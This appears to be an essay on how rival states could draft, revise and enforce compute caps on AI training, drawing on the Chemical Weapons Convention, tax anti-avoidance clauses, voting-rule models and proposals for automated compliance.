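The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, defines chemical weapons by purpose and also lists particular chemicals. Under the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

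A list of banned chemicals would not be enough on its own. No government would agree to ban chlorine, because factories and waterworks use it in bulk, but it is also poisonous, and an OPCW mission reported that attackers had used it as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. Russia called the report "a distorted image of reality" and France called the mission's work rigorous, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). A ban defined by purpose covers chlorine, but enforcing it means proving what someone did with the chemical.

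OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sorts chemicals into three lists, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The lists determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check, but the annex notes that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Inspectors therefore work with a fairly bright line, while the ban itself is closer to a standard.

The convention also makes the lists easier to change than the ban. Under *Article XV*, a single negative vote blocks an amendment to the main text. A change to the lists passes if the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends it and no country objects within 90 days. If one objects, the full conference decides. Changes normally take effect 180 days after members receive notice, so everyone knows which list applies on a given day.

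The lists stayed the same for more than twenty years. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Executive Council agreed in January 2019. It voted down a rival Russian proposal to add five families, and Russia objected to the first proposal in April. After Russia revised its own proposal, the conference accepted both that November. Costanzi Research gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes would take effect.

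That was 600 days after the first proposal, compared with about 360 if no one had objected. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the general ban already made it a breach to hurt someone with the Salisbury poison, whether or not it was on a list. If a cap on training compute falls behind the technology, no wider ban fills the gap unless the drafters have written one.

### Nineteen years to settle one phrase

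The general ban also has problems with clarity. One of the permitted purposes is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". According to a US State Department statement quoted in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre in 2002 with a chemical that acts on the central nervous system, and 129 hostages died. The department also said some countries might be using the exemption to hide work on weapons.

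In December 2021, the member states voted 85 to 10 that spraying such chemicals does not count as law enforcement. OPCW (2021) explains that its scientific advisers had studied drugs such as fentanyl, which are safe in a hospital but can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. According to TASS, Russia's envoy complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, and that about 10,000 such substances are used in farming, medicine and other fields.

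The complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the decision concerns only one way of using these chemicals for one purpose. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) does not restrict their other permitted uses, and a police force that sprays a crowd with fentanyl has plainly crossed the line. Russia also maintains that only a consensus can bind members, so a decision by vote has no legal force. That objection is harder to answer. The vote made the meaning clearer for most countries, but not for Russia, whose conduct had raised the question.

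### A clause against schemes

A general clause can also keep the specific rules short. The law professor David Weisbach made this argument about tax in 1999. A simple tax rule can treat a few transactions wrongly without much harm, as long as they stay rare. But if the wrong treatment saves tax, advisers will find those transactions and sell them to clients, and the legislature has to write another rule for each scheme. A clause that lets the authorities disregard transactions designed to avoid tax makes many of these extra rules unnecessary.

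A cap on each training run invites the same kind of scheme. A company could train a model to just under the cap, stop for a week, and then continue training it as a "new" run. The drafters could define a run by its dates, data, staff and starting point, but companies would look for gaps in the definition. The drafters could instead add one sentence forbidding any series of runs arranged mainly to avoid the cap.

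The clause should work in only one direction. Exceeding the cap would always be a breach, even if a company claimed to have respected the cap's purpose. Staying under the cap would usually be enough, but companies just below it would be less certain that they had complied.

Courts have struggled with clauses like this. Choi (2019) reports in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* that the usual tests, which weigh many facts about the taxpayer's case, have led to inconsistency and confusion. Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, describes judges who follow a law's wording closely and increasingly reject or limit such doctrines because taxpayers need to rely on the text. Rivals with no court to settle disputes would probably disagree more often.

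Suppose that, in the earlier model of a deal without a court, a general clause raises the crude rule's false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% because the parties sometimes mistake an honest project for a scheme. The deal's value falls from 118 to 89. To make up for this, the clause would have to close enough loopholes to raise the benefit per period from 7 to about 9.2. It could well do so if evasion is easy, but if the cap has few gaps, the parties are better off without the clause.

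### Who may move the number?

The parties could keep the definition and let someone change the number. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have initially covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) notes that a state agency could have changed the operations threshold from January 2027, but that the dollar threshold could have changed only with inflation. Such a limit is as clear as a fixed one on any given day. It is less clear mainly for companies planning ahead, because a training run can last months and the number might change before it ends. A notice period like the convention's 180 days would largely solve this.

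The more serious problem is that whoever can tighten the limit can usually loosen it too. Each review gives companies and governments another chance to press for a higher cap, and a company that has just bought many chips will press hard. The parties to a review can also trade concessions. Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, writes that Russia dropped its objection to listing Novichok after the other states accepted its own proposal. That trade made the lists longer, but in a vote to lower a compute cap, a party might demand an exemption for a favoured project in return for its support.

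Voting rules can make loosening harder. Suppose five states vote on changes. Each state has a 90% chance of supporting a tightening that the evidence justifies and, because its companies want looser rules, a 50% chance of supporting a loosening that the evidence doesn't justify.

| Votes needed | Chance that the justified tightening passes | Chance that the unjustified loosening passes |
|---|---|---|
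| 3 of 5 | 99% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 19% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 3% |

If every change needs the same majority, the parties must accept either frequent mistakes or frequent deadlock. They do better by requiring four votes to tighten and five to loosen. The figures are based on independent votes, which makes the arrangement look better than it is, since states whose companies all want a higher cap will tend to vote together. If only two states matter, each will probably insist on a veto. A state that loses a vote may also leave the agreement or, like Russia in 2021, deny that the result binds it.

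The parties could go further and allow only tightening. This removes the pressure to loosen, but it also makes every mistaken tightening permanent, so states would be slower to tighten. Under such a rule, the American guidelines on gene splicing would have kept their early precautions even after evidence showed the work was safer than people had feared.

Scheduling the changes in advance avoids repeated bargaining and lets everyone plan. For example, a cap of 10^24 operations might fall by a factor of three every year, to match one estimate of how fast algorithms improve. After three years it would be about 3.7 × 10^22. But the schedule depends on an accurate forecast. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, a run at the cap after three years would be 37 times as powerful as the parties had intended. If they only doubled in efficiency each year, the cap would by then be more than three times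 stricter than necessary.

An agreement can combine a schedule with a vote. The cap would fall each year unless, say, four of the five states voted to stop it. The states that want a looser limit would then have to win enough votes, and deadlock would leave the schedule in place.

### Agreements that run out

An expiry date is a blunter way to force a revision. The INF Treaty had no expiry date and could not adapt when other countries built missiles, but New START had one and expired with nothing to replace it.

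An approaching expiry date can also weaken compliance. In the model, the crude rule withstood a gain from cheating of about 99 because each side had a long future of cooperation to lose. If the deal is certain to end and ten periods remain after the current one, the rule withstands a gain of only 46. With three periods remaining it withstands 17, and in the last period it withstands none. The true figures are lower, because a side that expects cheating in the last period has less reason to comply in the one before. An expiry date is safer when both sides expect to renew.

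What happens if talks fail therefore matters more than the deadline itself. If the old limit stays in force until the parties replace it, the agreement doesn't end suddenly, but a side that prefers the outdated limit can stall. If the limit tightens automatically, the side that wants it loosened has to negotiate, but it may also refuse to sign such an agreement or walk out just before the deadline.

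### Letting a company prove it is an exception

The parties can also keep the number and let a company argue that its case is different. The number then creates a rebuttable presumption, which holds until someone disproves it. In the EU, for example, the developer of a model above the systemic-risk threshold may present evidence that the model is an exception. It makes sense to require this evidence from the company because it usually knows most about its own model.

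The value of exemptions depends on how well assessors can tell harmless runs from dangerous ones. In the example of 100 training runs, a crude cap stopped eight dangerous runs, each with an expected loss of 50, and 20 harmless runs, each worth 2. Suppose companies can now ask for exemptions, and assessors correctly approve 16 of the 20 harmless runs, which recovers 32. If they also wrongly approve a tenth of the dangerous runs, the expected loss is 40, so the parties would be better off granting no exemptions.

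The assessors would break even if they wrongly approved 8% of the dangerous runs. If each dangerous run had an expected loss of 500, the break-even rate would be only 0.8%. A presumption is much easier to justify when crossing the line triggers a duty to report, as in the EU, than when the line is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

The procedure also needs a judge whose decision all parties will accept. Rivals without one can keep the clear line as the default, so that a run remains illegal until every other party has accepted the evidence. A company that went ahead without their approval would be in breach, however good its evidence was. But a rival could reject good evidence just to hold a competitor back.

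### Principles first, or a crude line first?

So far, the parties have started with a number and looked for ways to adjust it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends nearly the reverse for regulating the most advanced AI. Under its approach, lawmakers should begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. Some rules could be specific from the start, such as those listing the facts developers must report.

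The paper argues that the risks are poorly understood and many safety methods are immature, so a detailed rule might require the wrong thing. Developers have most of the expertise, and a principle gives them a reason to invent better methods rather than just follow a fixed procedure. A regulator should also find it easier to judge whether a company's approach is adequate than to design one. Principles leave companies less certain what the law requires, but the few that build the most advanced models are rich enough to cope with that.

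GovAI doesn't want companies to interpret the principles by themselves, because their incentives differ from the public's. Regulators would therefore need powers to investigate and to correct what they find, and some might work permanently in the companies' offices. The paper acknowledges that these incentives are also an argument for rules, since companies may abuse the freedom that a principle gives them. It adds that a regime with more rules might be better if adequate safety measures already existed, if outsiders could develop them as well as the companies could, or if legal certainty were a main goal. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules, which regulators later modified using a more principle-based approach.

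The nuclear industry's own inspectors, who relied on judgement and were backed by a regulator, succeeded, which is good evidence for GovAI's view. But Anthropic had trouble applying its own thresholds, which counts against that view because a regulator might find judging a safety case nearly as hard as writing a rule.

Biologists began with a moratorium on gene splicing, which gave them time to work out detailed precautions. But that pause was short and little money was at stake. An AI company would lose far more from a pause, and a provisional numerical limit might last for decades if changing it required everyone's consent. A crude line also protects only against what it covers, and people who know little about a danger may draw it in the wrong place.

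Whether to start with principles or a crude limit depends largely on who oversees the companies. Within one country, a regulator with enough staff and access can start with principles and correct bad decisions as it learns. Rival states have no such regulator over them. If they agreed only to keep risks "acceptable", each could approve its own projects and suspect the other's, so a crude limit is the better place to start. They could still apply GovAI's approach to their own companies below that limit, and use what they learned when they revised the limit.

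### If AI makes complicated rules cheap

Simple rules may lose one of their advantages as AI takes over the work of compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they usually disagree about AI regulation, argue that AI systems will be able to test models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write legally required reports, and track changes in the law. Regulators could use AI to draft and compare many versions of a rule, and to answer companies' questions almost immediately.

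Kaplow's cost comparison shows what this would change. In the earlier example, a rule saved 3 per use compared with a standard and made up its extra writing cost after 30 uses. If AI cuts every cost by 90%, the break-even point is still 30. But suppose the rule is crude and does an extra 0.5 of harm each time. At the old costs, it would still break even after 36 uses. At the new costs, it saves only 0.3 per use, less than the harm it does, so it never breaks even. Lower compliance costs don't favour standards as such, but they make a poorly fitting rule harder to justify. For the same reason, they strengthen the case for a detailed rule over a simple one.

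Automation will not reduce some costs. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that an AI system can't guard a data centre, replace human testers where the law requires them, or shorten a waiting period. A company that must wait six months before releasing a model's weights would still have to wait the full six months.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that a law could be written to take effect only once compliance is cheap. In their example, a law on exporting models that could help people engineer pathogens would start one month after the US commerce secretary found a suitable automated test. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model and be wrong no more than 1% of the time, both for models the law covers and for models it doesn't. They acknowledge that the dangerous models might arrive before the test does, in which case the law would start too late.

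A 1% error rate may be good enough for a domestic regulator, who can have a person review each result, but it could be a problem for rivals. If they ran the test on 100 harmless models and its errors were independent, they would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The parties have more reason to run tests when they are cheap, and running more tests produces more false alarms unless the tests also become more accurate.

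O'Keefe and Frazier also propose that companies using an approved compliance system be presumed to have obeyed the law. A company would lose this protection if it manipulated the system or gave it incomplete information. But someone has to discover the manipulation, and the company controls most of the evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that a malicious developer could use an automated test for dangerous models to train one, by rewarding the model whenever it scored as more dangerous. A company could instead adjust its model until the test no longer detected the danger.

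Rivals could try to make a complex rule as clear as a bright line by agreeing on a single program to identify breaches. A breach would be whatever the program flagged when both sides ran it on the same records. This would settle many arguments about what the rule meant, even if the rule was thousands of pages long. But the parties would have to keep the program fixed between revisions, and each could use its own copy to search for violations that the program missed. Other governments and the public would find the program's results harder to check than a count of missiles.

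The program also wouldn't help much with distrust. The United States and China would each be reluctant to rely on a checker built by the other. If they built one together, they would still have to give it records of what each country's chips had done. A government that suspects its rival of hiding a data centre won't be reassured when the program finds nothing wrong with the records from the rival's other data centres.
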